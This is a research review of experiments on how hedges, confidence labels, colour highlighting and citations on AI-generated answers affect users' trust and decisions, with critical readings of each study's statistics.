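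Hedges also made people less likely to accept right answers, which the group averages do not show. An impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of right answers by about 12 points, and a first-person hedge lowered it by about 3. This matters more for an accurate system because more of its answers are right. If a system were right 80% of the time and people reacted as they did here, adding an impersonal hedge to 100 randomly chosen answers would prevent about 3 mistakes and cause about 9. A first-person hedge would prevent about 2 and cause 2 or 3. Adding hedges at random is therefore a poor idea for an accurate system, unless they really do make people more suspicious elsewhere and that suspicion is useful.

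The yes-or-no format also makes hedging look more helpful than it would be for open-ended questions. A user who rejects a wrong "yes" is left with the right answer, but rejecting a wrong phone number doesn't reveal the correct one.

### When the wording follows the model's confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied how hedging only when a system has low confidence would affect people's beliefs. Their paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

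The 301 participants read a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its word probabilities but did not show it to participants. They selected questions across the full range of confidence, which made the models less accurate than usual, at between 50% and 63%.

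They used two measures. *Calibration error* shows how far confidence departs from accuracy. The researchers sorted answers into bins by confidence, took the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged those differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

The other measure is a *discrimination score*, which statisticians call the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A system can do well on calibration but badly on discrimination, or the reverse. For example, a system that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers.

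| Model and measure | Model's confidence | People's belief, usual wording | People's belief, adjusted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

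People who read the models' usual explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' own probabilities distinguished them much better, so they contained useful information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey.

In a second set of experiments, participants saw a long explanation, a short one, or just the answer with a statement of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was right. Discrimination scores were 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements. Adding detail to make a system seem more transparent may therefore just make it more persuasive.

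The same experiments varied whether an explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more likely to believe an answer when the phrase expressed more confidence. The researchers assigned these phrases without regard to the model's confidence. They then simulated a system whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the judgements where the two happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" fitted confidence of up to 65% and "sure" fitted confidence above 75%.

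Matched wording closed about 65% of the discrimination gap between people and model for GPT-3.5, 51% for GPT-4o and 35% for PaLM 2. These figures are probably too high, because Steyvers and colleagues picked the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the discrimination score was 0.649, which still closes about 37% of the gap.

But people's decisions didn't improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also gave their own answers, which were no more accurate with matched wording. They could better tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but they couldn't replace them with more accurate ones. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

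This result is almost the reverse of the one for the medical questions, where the hedges were unrelated to accuracy but people could search the internet and their decisions improved. In this experiment, the wording did track accuracy, but people had to rely on their own knowledge. Hedges seem to help only when users can act on them, which is usually true of people using a search engine but often not of someone listening to a spoken answer while driving.

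### Studies where hedging did not help

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) found in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that badly placed hedges can do harm. Their 210 participants judged recordings of a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI system must find and place it. One of the five groups could see the board, while the other four had to rely mainly on the system's message. Participants in all groups chose whether to accept the move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction.

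People who saw the system's ordinary messages but not the board accepted 78% of the wrong moves. For another group that couldn't see the board, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message and used their knowledge of the right answer to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves. This group accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. Some of the improvement came from the descriptions, since people could compare them with the instruction.

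No real system can identify which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers instead placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of right moves fell from 87% to 49%, and people's decisions did not improve. The model's confidence had a discrimination score of 0.5 on the moves in this study, so these hedges were in effect placed at random.

Poelitz and colleagues say the medical experiment also found that hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy. This is wrong for the comparison between groups, where first-person hedges raised accuracy from 64% to 73%. It fits the comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within each group, where accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points.

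Both experiments therefore tested hedges that were unrelated to accuracy, and the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. Participants in the puzzle experiment couldn't look anything up, and a doubtful move didn't show them which piece was correct. They were also choosing what they would do next in a recording, so undoing a good move had no consequences.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) provide a closer comparison in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*. They gave 192 people the same type of medical questions, again with four right and four wrong answers and access to search. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty the model, GPT-4o mini, reported for its answer. The bar made people less confident in their own final answers but didn't reliably change how often they agreed with the model. Acceptance fell from 83% to 77% for right answers and rose from 52% to 55% for wrong ones,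 while overall accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. These differences are all in the undesired direction, but they could be due to chance.

The obvious difference is that this experiment showed uncertainty as a bar, which a reader can ignore more easily than the words "I'm not sure" in the answer itself. The participants also had less room to improve, because many were already checking answers without a prompt. Their screen included a search panel, and even without the bar about half reported using their own internet search on a typical question, compared with 19% in the earlier experiment. Finally, Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the model's reported uncertainty without adjusting it, and they suspect that it was too overconfident to be helpful.

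### How reliable models' stated confidence is now

Most of these experiments used old models, so developers today need to know whether newer ones can place hedges well enough. The hedges that models write without prompting still look weak. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, asking each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. The models included no hedge in 75% of their wrong answers. Hedging had a discrimination score of only 0.56, and the models hedged their wrong answers about as often when the question was complete as when they had to guess what it referred to. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, and its instruction to answer concisely may have discouraged hedging.

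Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works better, though the results vary a lot between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration errors of about 0.07 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. The error also fell across versions of Claude Sonnet, from 0.17 for Sonnet 4 to 0.11 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.10 for Sonnet 4.6.

Newer models aren't always better calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions, which is closer to search than an exam is. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. In that harder version, models from six labs gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them with stated confidence above 80%.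 *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that two GPT-6 models were clearly overconfident when judging whether a text contained made-up claims.

For hedging, discrimination matters more than calibration, because a developer can correct a model that is always 16 points too confident but can't recover a distinction between right and wrong answers that is missing from its confidence scores. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier results and puts the usual discrimination score on realistic factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. The older models that Steyvers and colleagues used were already in that range. In the 2026 paper's example, a system that is wrong 25% of the time would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful ones. If it hedged the doubtful answers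 instead, users would still see them, but the same valid answers would carry an unnecessary warning.

The acceptance rates from the medical experiment allow a rough estimate of how much more often hedges must appear on wrong answers than on right ones to improve decisions. If a system is right 80% of the time, first-person hedges must be at least about one and a half times as likely on wrong answers, and impersonal hedges about three times. At 90% accuracy, these figures rise to between three and four times for first-person hedges and about seven times for impersonal ones. The models that Sadi and colleagues tested hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, a ratio of 2.2, which would be enough for first-person hedges at 80% accuracy but not at 90%.

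These thresholds come from small groups reacting to random hedges in 2023, and people might respond more strongly to hedges that had proved reliable. But the arithmetic still means that a system that makes fewer mistakes has to be better at recognising the ones that remain. A developer would do best to test a confidence score on the product's own questions and hedge only the answers with the very lowest scores. Most wrong answers would then still appear without a hedge, so users couldn't safely assume that an unhedged answer is right.

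## Uncertainty shown in colour: the car-buying experiments

A hedge such as "I'm not sure" applies to a whole answer, so users who take it seriously still have to work out which part to check. Colour can mark the doubtful part. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested this with people choosing between cars. On a task where the system usually got a figure wrong, about twice as many people chose correctly when low-confidence figures appeared in red.

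This is a large improvement, but the researchers designed the task so that the red marks would fall on the error and a second query would correct it. In another experiment, colouring the words of medical answers produced no improvement.

### Choosing a car with a language model

The first experiment, in spring 2023, did not use colour to show uncertainty. It compared an ordinary search engine, built on Bing, with a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose. The tool relied only on what the model had learned in training and didn't search the web or give links, so it was simpler than a typical conversational search system.

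Participants imagined they ran an urban delivery service and chose between two sport utility vehicles (SUVs). The better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, because it would hold more parcels and still be easy to park. Cargo space meant the space behind the driver with all other seats folded down. Each person did five tasks and could make up to ten queries per task.

The first four tasks used random pairs of popular SUVs. For the fifth, everyone got the same pair, which included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose the 4Runner because GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the seats up. They recruited 90 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks. The reported accuracy figures correspond to 80 of them, 29 using the search engine and 51 using the AI tool.

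| Measure | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |
| Right choice, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choice, 4Runner task | 93% | 47% |

People with the AI tool took about half as long as people with the search engine, liked their tool much more and did equally well on the first four tasks. On the 4Runner task, they were right only half as often. The two groups still rated the reliability of their results similarly, which suggests that the people who got wrong answers from the AI tool didn't know the answers were wrong.

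Everyone with the AI tool followed its answer on the 4Runner task, so the 27 people who got a wrong answer chose the wrong car and the 24 who got a right answer chose the right one. The answer they got depended on how they asked. Of the 30 who made only one query, 23 got a wrong answer, and most of them had pasted in the researchers' wording of the question. The 11 who made four or more queries got only correct answers. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that nobody asked again after seeing an abnormally small cargo figure for a large SUV.

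### How one figure reverses the choice

Published specifications show why this mistake mattered so much. In the researchers' example query, the other car is the 2020 GMC Terrain. Autoblog's *2020 Toyota 4Runner SR5 4dr 4x4* lists both cargo figures for the 4Runner, and Ryan's *2020 GMC Terrain Review* lists both for the Terrain.

| Car | Seats | Cargo space (cubic feet) | Length (inches) | Ratio |
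|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Runner | Folded | 89.7 | 190.2 | 0.472 |
| 4Runner | Up | 47.2 | 190.2 | 0.248 |
| Terrain | Folded | 63.3 | 182.3 | 0.347 |
| Terrain | Up | 29.6 | 182.3 | 0.162 |

With the seats folded in both cars, the 4Runner wins, 0.472 to 0.347. If the tool uses the seats-up figure only for the 4Runner, the 4Runner loses, 0.248 to 0.347.

To check this answer without any marks, a user would have to look up four measurements and redo two divisions. With a red mark on 47.2, the user only has to ask how much cargo space the 4Runner has with the seats folded. The reply, 89.7, gives a new ratio of 89.7 ÷ 190.2 = 0.472, which reverses the choice.

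Most other mistakes in this answer would have mattered less. If the tool had used the seats-up figure for both cars, the 4Runner would still have won, by 0.248 to 0.162. With the right cargo figure, the tool could have overstated the 4Runner's length by more than five feet without changing the result. A mark is therefore most useful on a figure that the decision depends on, and a confidence score doesn't measure whether the decision depends on a figure.

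The user also has to check carefully. Edmunds' *Used 2020 Toyota 4Runner SR5* page lists 47.2 cubic feet simply as "Cargo Capacity", so a quick look there would seem to confirm the mistake. But 27 of the 29 people with the search engine chose the right car, so the web was usually good enough for this question.

### How the researchers coloured the figures

The second experiment had 120 participants, three tasks and three groups. Everyone used an AI tool that gave the same text in reply to the same query, and only the colouring differed:

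- One group saw plain text.
- One group saw low-confidence figures in red.
- One group saw low-confidence figures in red and high-confidence figures in green.

The colour of each figure depended on the probability that the model gave its token, which is a word or piece of a word. Figures were red if that probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. For a number such as 47.2, the researchers used only the probability of "47". For a number below 1, such as 0.248, they used only the probability of the digits after the decimal point. They piloted schemes with more than two colours but found them less effective.

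OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5, so the researchers switched to the older GPT-3. The accuracy figures from the two experiments therefore aren't directly comparable.

The researchers also controlled when the model would be right. They put the correct measurements in its hidden instructions for every query in the first two tasks and for all but the first query in the third. For that query, the model had to rely on memory and often gave a wrong figure with low confidence. Anyone who noticed the red and asked again would get an answer based on the correct measurements.

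### What the colours changed

| Measure | No colour | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, error task | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Queries, error task | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Queries per task, first two tasks | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 5) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

Red marks alone raised accuracy on the error task by 27 percentage points, and red and green together raised it by 32. These estimates are imprecise because each group had about 40 people. The reported tests imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 49 points for red alone and 11 to 53 for both colours. The colours very probably helped, but the experiment provides little evidence that adding green to red made a difference.

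The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Spatharioti and colleagues analysed participants whose first query asked for the whole comparison. When the answer was wrong, 15 of 31 people shown colours asked a meaningful follow-up question, compared with 2 of 19 people not shown them. When the answer was right, 5 of 24 people shown colours did so, compared with 2 of 19 without. People shown colours therefore made most of their extra checks when the answer was wrong.

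Even so, about half of the people who got a wrong answer with colours didn't follow it up, and more than 40% of each group shown colours chose the wrong car. They may have missed the colours or not understood them. They also earned $5 whether or not they were right, so they had little reason to make the extra effort.

The paper's abstract overstates the result when it says that the colours improved accuracy "without affecting other outcomes". Both groups that saw colours spent more time and made more queries on the error task, though this was how they found the mistake. On the first two tasks, where the model was mostly right, accuracy was high and similar in all three groups. People who saw red and green were slightly slower on these tasks, but those who saw only red were not measurably slower.

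The coloured groups also made about 0.4 more queries per task when the model was mostly right, although this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, and 5 of every 100 answers contain an error like the one about the 4Runner, we roughly estimate that colours would prevent 1.5 wrong choices per 100 answers and lead to 40 extra queries on answers that were already right. Those extra queries seem worthwhile for someone buying a car, but not for someone settling a trivial question.

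The colours had no statistically significant effect on satisfaction, but the experiment could easily have missed one. For red and green together, the data are compatible with anything from no drop in satisfaction to a drop of about one point out of five. Participants who saw colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. The researchers think the colours may have made participants consider how reliable the tool was.

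### Where the method might fail

The confidence signal in this experiment was unusually good. When the instructions included the correct measurements, the model only had to copy them, and copied text tends to have a high probability. When the measurements were missing, the model had to recall them, and its confidence dropped. The colours therefore mostly separated copied figures from recalled ones.

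A search system copies most of its figures from web pages, so if it took 47.2 from the Edmunds page, the number would probably appear in green. The ratio could be green too, since 0.248 is the correct result of dividing 47.2 by 190.2. The 4Runner error came from using a real figure for something other than what was asked, and word probabilities are a poor way to catch that kind of error.

The second query was also unusually reliable. Outside the experiment, a model that has mixed up two cargo figures once may do so again, and a user who asks the same tool twice could become more confident in the mistake. A link to a specification page would be a more independent check, but this tool provided no links.

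Many answers don't depend on a single number. A recommendation for an email service may rest on several loosely worded claims, and colouring one of them doesn't make it obvious what the user should ask next. Spatharioti and colleagues add that people may not bother to check a doubtful figure when an approximate one will do, as with the calories in a food.

The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues tested colour shading under less favourable conditions. Besides the group that saw one uncertainty bar for the whole answer, 48 people saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shading for words to which the model gave a lower probability. They could hover over a word to see its exact score, and could also set how uncertain a word had to be before the interface highlighted it.

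| Measure | No uncertainty shown | Words shaded red |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Accepted right answers | 83% | 89% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 52% | 57% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 64.8% |

Shading made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and didn't make their own answers more accurate. This is surprising, since red usually suggests a problem. People may have taken the unshaded words as a sign that most of the answer was sound, but the experiment didn't test this.

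The two experiments also differed in what they coloured. The car tool marked only measurements, where a low probability often reflects uncertainty about the number itself. The medical interface could shade any word, including words where only the phrasing was uncertain. As with the bar, the researchers didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty scores.

A third group in the medical experiment saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty score. This group opened fewer links than the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%. Their accuracy was about the same. More detail about uncertainty can therefore lead people to check less.

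Developers could instead highlight what users are most likely to need to correct. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an experiment with programmers in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that highlighting the parts of AI-written code people were most likely to edit was more effective than highlighting the parts with low word probabilities. A search system might similarly learn which kinds of figures users most often have to correct, but it would need records of those corrections.

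### When the colours are wrong

Spatharioti and colleagues didn't test misleading colours. A real system would sometimes mark a correct figure red, and sometimes mark a wrong one green or leave it unmarked.

Unnecessary red marks waste time and may lead people to reject good answers. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust even when it signalled high confidence, and this lower trust might also lead people to reject good answers.

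Missing marks are probably more dangerous. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted passages. If the marks depend on agreement between repeated answers, the model's most consistent errors go unmarked.

Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested how well uncertainty scores identify false details, such as names, in generated text. One method flagged names such as "American" and "A Bronx Tale" even when they were accurate, while another missed many false details.

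Given this evidence, using green seems a bad risk. It added little or nothing to red in the car experiment, and when the system misses an error, green makes the incorrect text look reliable. Without green, users can still read meaning into unmarked text, but the system doesn't explicitly claim that the text is reliable.

### Confidence labels on chatbot answers

A much larger study did test confidence indicators that were wrong, although they applied to the whole answer. *When Should I Trust This?* combined interviews with 8 people, a survey of 1,000 and a June 2025 experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Warren, Eser and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta published the results in October 2026.

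Each participant looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block or finding the usual dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was either right or wrong, and some errors were serious. For example, the wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

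Participants saw one of six designs: no indicator, a label reading high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), the same high or low rating in a more prominent bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. The confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. Participants then rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot, and rated their trust again after learning whether the answer was correct.

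People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and wrong ones at 3.62. They also gave high-confidence answers an average of 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62, so the label affected their ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did.

The researchers found no interaction between confidence and correctness, so the two effects can simply be added to give a rough estimate of each combination:

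| Answer | High confidence shown | Low confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3.85 | 3.70 |
| Wrong | 3.69 | 3.54 |

The gap between right and wrong answers is about 0.3 points when the indicator matches the answer, and practically disappears when every indicator is reversed. So an accurate label would roughly double people's ability to separate good answers from bad ones, but that ability would still be weak because it starts so low.

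After participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference to their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Warren and colleagues argue that confident wrong answers damage trust more than hesitant right ones, and suggest that indicators should err on the side of caution. The first claim is true, but mostly because wrong answers lower trust. The confidence level shown had a much smaller effect. Trust fell by 0.57 on average after a high-confidence indicator and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. People who saw high confidence also tended to start with more trust, so their trust had further to fall.

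These small effects are consistent with the large one in the car experiment. Warren and colleagues measured participants' opinions about a screenshot. Unlike those participants, the car buyers had a decision to make and could ask again, and the red marks they saw pointed to a particular figure.

Another problem with labels on whole answers, the interviews suggest, is that people disagree about what they mean. Some interviewees took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One, P3, took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and saw no need to check again. Another, P7, suggested putting the less certain parts in bold with a request to fact-check them. Unlike red shading alone, this would at least make the purpose of the marks clear.

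## Citations that raise trust even when they are invented

Two experiments from March 2024 tested whether source links reassure people who never open them. Both found that people trusted AI answers slightly more when the answers had citations. In the larger one, people didn't react when a link was broken or irrelevant. The smaller experiment replaced every citation with an irrelevant one, but its evidence that irrelevant citations still raise trust is weaker than its abstract suggests.

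### Nine queries and six versions of the answers

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, report an experiment with 4,927 people, recruited online to match the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Li and Aral registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Every participant read answers to the same nine queries. Five were policy questions that divide Americans, such as whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. The other four covered policies to fight inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harmful effects of climate change.

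The researchers collected the answers in January 2024 from Google's AI Overviews, then called the Search Generative Experience. They kept the text the same for everyone and varied what came with it. Each participant was in one of six groups:

- *Plain AI answer:* the text alone, without links.
- *Traditional search:* the same text in the layout of an ordinary Google extract, with a statement that AI had not written it.
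- *References:* the text with clickable links. In some answers, one link was broken or irrelevant.
- *Highlighting:* the text with some statements marked in orange, or some in orange and others in green.
- *Explanation:* a description of how AI Overviews work, with their pros and cons, followed by the plain answers.
- *Social feedback:* a line giving the percentage of users who had found such information helpful. The number was random, either between 65 and 95 or between 5 and 35.

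After each answer, participants rated on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five into a trust score. The five ratings tended to rise and fall together after this reversal, so the average is a reasonable summary of participants' impressions. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with an interested friend, but they never had to make a decision based on an answer.

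### How much each feature changed trust

| Feature, compared with a plain AI answer | Trust (7-point scale) | Willingness to share (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| References | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| Highlighting | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Social feedback, high and low percentages combined | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Traditional search | +0.04 | +0.14 |

These effects are small. Trust scores varied by about 1.2 points even among similar people reading the same answer, so references raised trust by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

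They are also less certain than the main analysis suggests, because it treats the nine ratings from each person as independent, although someone who trusts one answer is likely to trust the next. Li and Aral's second test avoids this problem by randomly reshuffling people among the groups 500 times. In about 3% of the reshuffles, the difference in trust was as large as the one for references, so the effect is probably real, but the evidence isn't overwhelming. The paper also concludes that people trust AI search less than traditional search. That difference in trust did not hold up in the second test, though the difference in willingness to share did.

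The explanation had no average effect, perhaps because it was both reassuring and cautionary. People read that relying on high-quality web results significantly reduces made-up claims, but that misinterpretation and bias remain problems. Those who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it, so they may have noticed mainly the reassurance.

Trust was 0.21 points lower when social feedback showed a low percentage than when it showed a high one. This difference is more than twice the effect of references, even though the percentages were unrelated to the answers. In the table, social feedback also looks ineffective, but only because the effects of the high and low percentages cancelled out.

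### What happened when a link was bad

Li and Aral tested bad links on seven of the nine queries. Three of those seven answers, chosen at random for each participant, contained one bad link. The link was broken for five of the queries and led to an irrelevant page for the other two. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for answers with a bad link, which could easily be due to chance. They conclude that references increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated".

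This test is weaker than that conclusion implies. Every answer in this part of the experiment included valid links alongside any invented ones, so someone who opened a link might well have found a good page. The data also can't rule out a drop in trust of several hundredths of a point, which would cancel much of the gain from having references.

The two remaining queries happen to provide a more worrying example. Google's answer about fighting inflation included policies for the opposite problem, deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight it. Its answer about vaccines recommended a booster for people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article gave a much wider age range. Li and Aral left both mistakes in the answers.

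References significantly raised trust in the inflation answer, one of only three queries where they did so. A careful reader could have used the linked deflation article to find the mistake, but references still made the answer more credible on average. References had no significant effect on trust in the vaccine answer. This is only one query, but unlike the replaced links, it involved a real error in both the answer and its source.

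*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11% of claims in AI Overviews collected in March and April 2026.

### Who responded most to references

References raised trust more among people without a college degree than among graduates, more among people outside the technology industry than among those in it, and more among Democrats than among Republicans. How often people used AI made no significant difference, although Li and Aral list people with less AI experience among those more affected in their closing discussion.

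A later paper, *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026), concludes that less educated and less "tech savvy" people are more vulnerable to errors in AI search. The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong. People without a degree and people outside technology trusted AI answers less to begin with, so references may have brought them closer to everyone else's level of trust without making them too trusting. The comparison also combines good and bad links, so it can't show that these groups are worse at noticing bad ones.

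### Clicks and time

People shown references spent about 6 seconds longer on each page than people shown plain answers, who typically spent around 50 seconds. They also made 0.33 more clicks. People shown highlighting spent about 5 seconds less and made 0.41 fewer clicks.

The click counts are hard to interpret because they include every click on the page, even those on the rating scales. People in the explanation group saw the same answer pages as people in the plain-answer group, yet they made 0.44 fewer clicks, so an increase of 0.33 is poor evidence that people were opening links.

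The extra time is better evidence that people paid some attention to the references. Most of it came in the first three queries. But a bad link made no detectable difference to how long people spent on an answer. Li and Aral also found that people who saw a bad link in their first answer, when they were spending the most time, did not trust that answer or later ones any less.

Li and Aral also found that people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it. They suggest that these people may have evaluated the answer less critically. But each additional point of trust was associated with only about one second less, and trust explained about 0.1% of the variation in time. This difference is much too small to show that trust made people careless.

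### Citations taken from other people's questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested answers in which none of the citations were relevant. Each of the 303 participants asked ten questions of their own. GPT-4 answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and some saw five. Each citation was a bracketed number that showed a web address when the participant hovered over it. To find relevant citations, the software searched Google for pages matching the finished answer. For participants in the random condition, it instead used addresses from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about sales software.

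Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance, so a developer who only wanted to raise trust would gain little from adding more than one citation.

These averages mix relevant and random citations. The supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* separates them with a regression that also accounts for participants' backgrounds. Relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points, and random ones scored 0.268 points lower than relevant ones. The effect of random citations compared with none is therefore

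0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126 points on a 10-point scale.

The results reported by Ding and colleagues don't establish their abstract's claim that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". They tested relevant citations against none and random citations against relevant ones, but did not report a test of all random citations against none. A rough calculation from the group sizes and the spread of ratings gives a standard error of about 0.1 for that comparison, so an increase of 0.126 could be due to chance.

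The true uncertainty is larger still because this analysis, like Li and Aral's main one, treats repeated ratings from the same person as independent. The effect of relevant citations is more than four times its reported standard error and would probably remain statistically significant after a correction, but the effect of random citations would not. The safer conclusion is that random citations did not lower trust compared with no citations. This is still a problem, because a reader who finds that an answer about the Moon cites a page about sales software has good reason to be suspicious.

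In the later and larger screenshot experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who saw source icons did not trust the chatbot significantly more than people who saw no indicator. This doesn't contradict Li and Aral, because with roughly 520 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.17 standard deviations or more, around twice the effect Li and Aral found. The icons were also part of a static image, so people couldn't open them.

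### What the people who checked can tell us

Readers can only become suspicious of random citations if they look at them. In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants hovered over the citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). But 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least once, so checking was occasional but spread across many people. This fits the survey by Warren and colleagues, in which 95% of 1,000 AI users said they verified chatbot answers sometimes but not always.

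Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, when they interviewed and observed 20 people using Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy to participants, but they felt no need to check them. When they did check facts, they often used the same sources as Copilot, which could have revealed a misquotation but probably not a mistake in the source itself.

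In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The researchers had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, a citation raises trust because it makes checking possible, and the people who check are those who trust the answer less.

The result is consistent with that theory, but it can't show that checking lowers trust, because participants chose which answers to check. There are several ways to get the same pattern:

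- Someone who already doubts an answer has more reason to look at its source.
- A difficult question might make people both less trusting and more curious.
- Checking might reveal an irrelevant address, which then lowers trust.

Two other results suggest that discovering a citation was irrelevant had little effect. People who checked an answer's random citations rated it 7.55 on average, which isn't reliably different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. They also didn't trust the next few answers any less. But both comparisons rest on few checks, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

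People shown random citations also hovered over them less often than people shown relevant ones did. This is odd because both kinds appear as bracketed numbers and look the same until someone hovers over them. Some people may have found a useless address and decided the rest weren't worth checking, or the two groups may have differed by chance.

A better test would ask a randomly chosen half of the participants to check every citation by opening the linked page, then compare their trust with that of the other half. Participants can tell from a web address that a source is about the wrong subject, but they have to read the page to see whether it supports a particular sentence.

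### A small study where bad citations mattered

The best evidence that people sometimes react to bad citations comes from a pilot study with only six participants. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025) gave participants obscure quiz questions with chatbot answers. Half the answers were wrong, and some began with "I'm not sure". Participants couldn't search elsewhere, but they could click a button to open the cited source, which either supported the answer or was clearly unrelated to it. They then decided whether to adopt each answer.

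| Citation | Answers adopted, no hedge | Answers adopted, with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the answer | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Unrelated to the answer | 60.0% | 50.0% |

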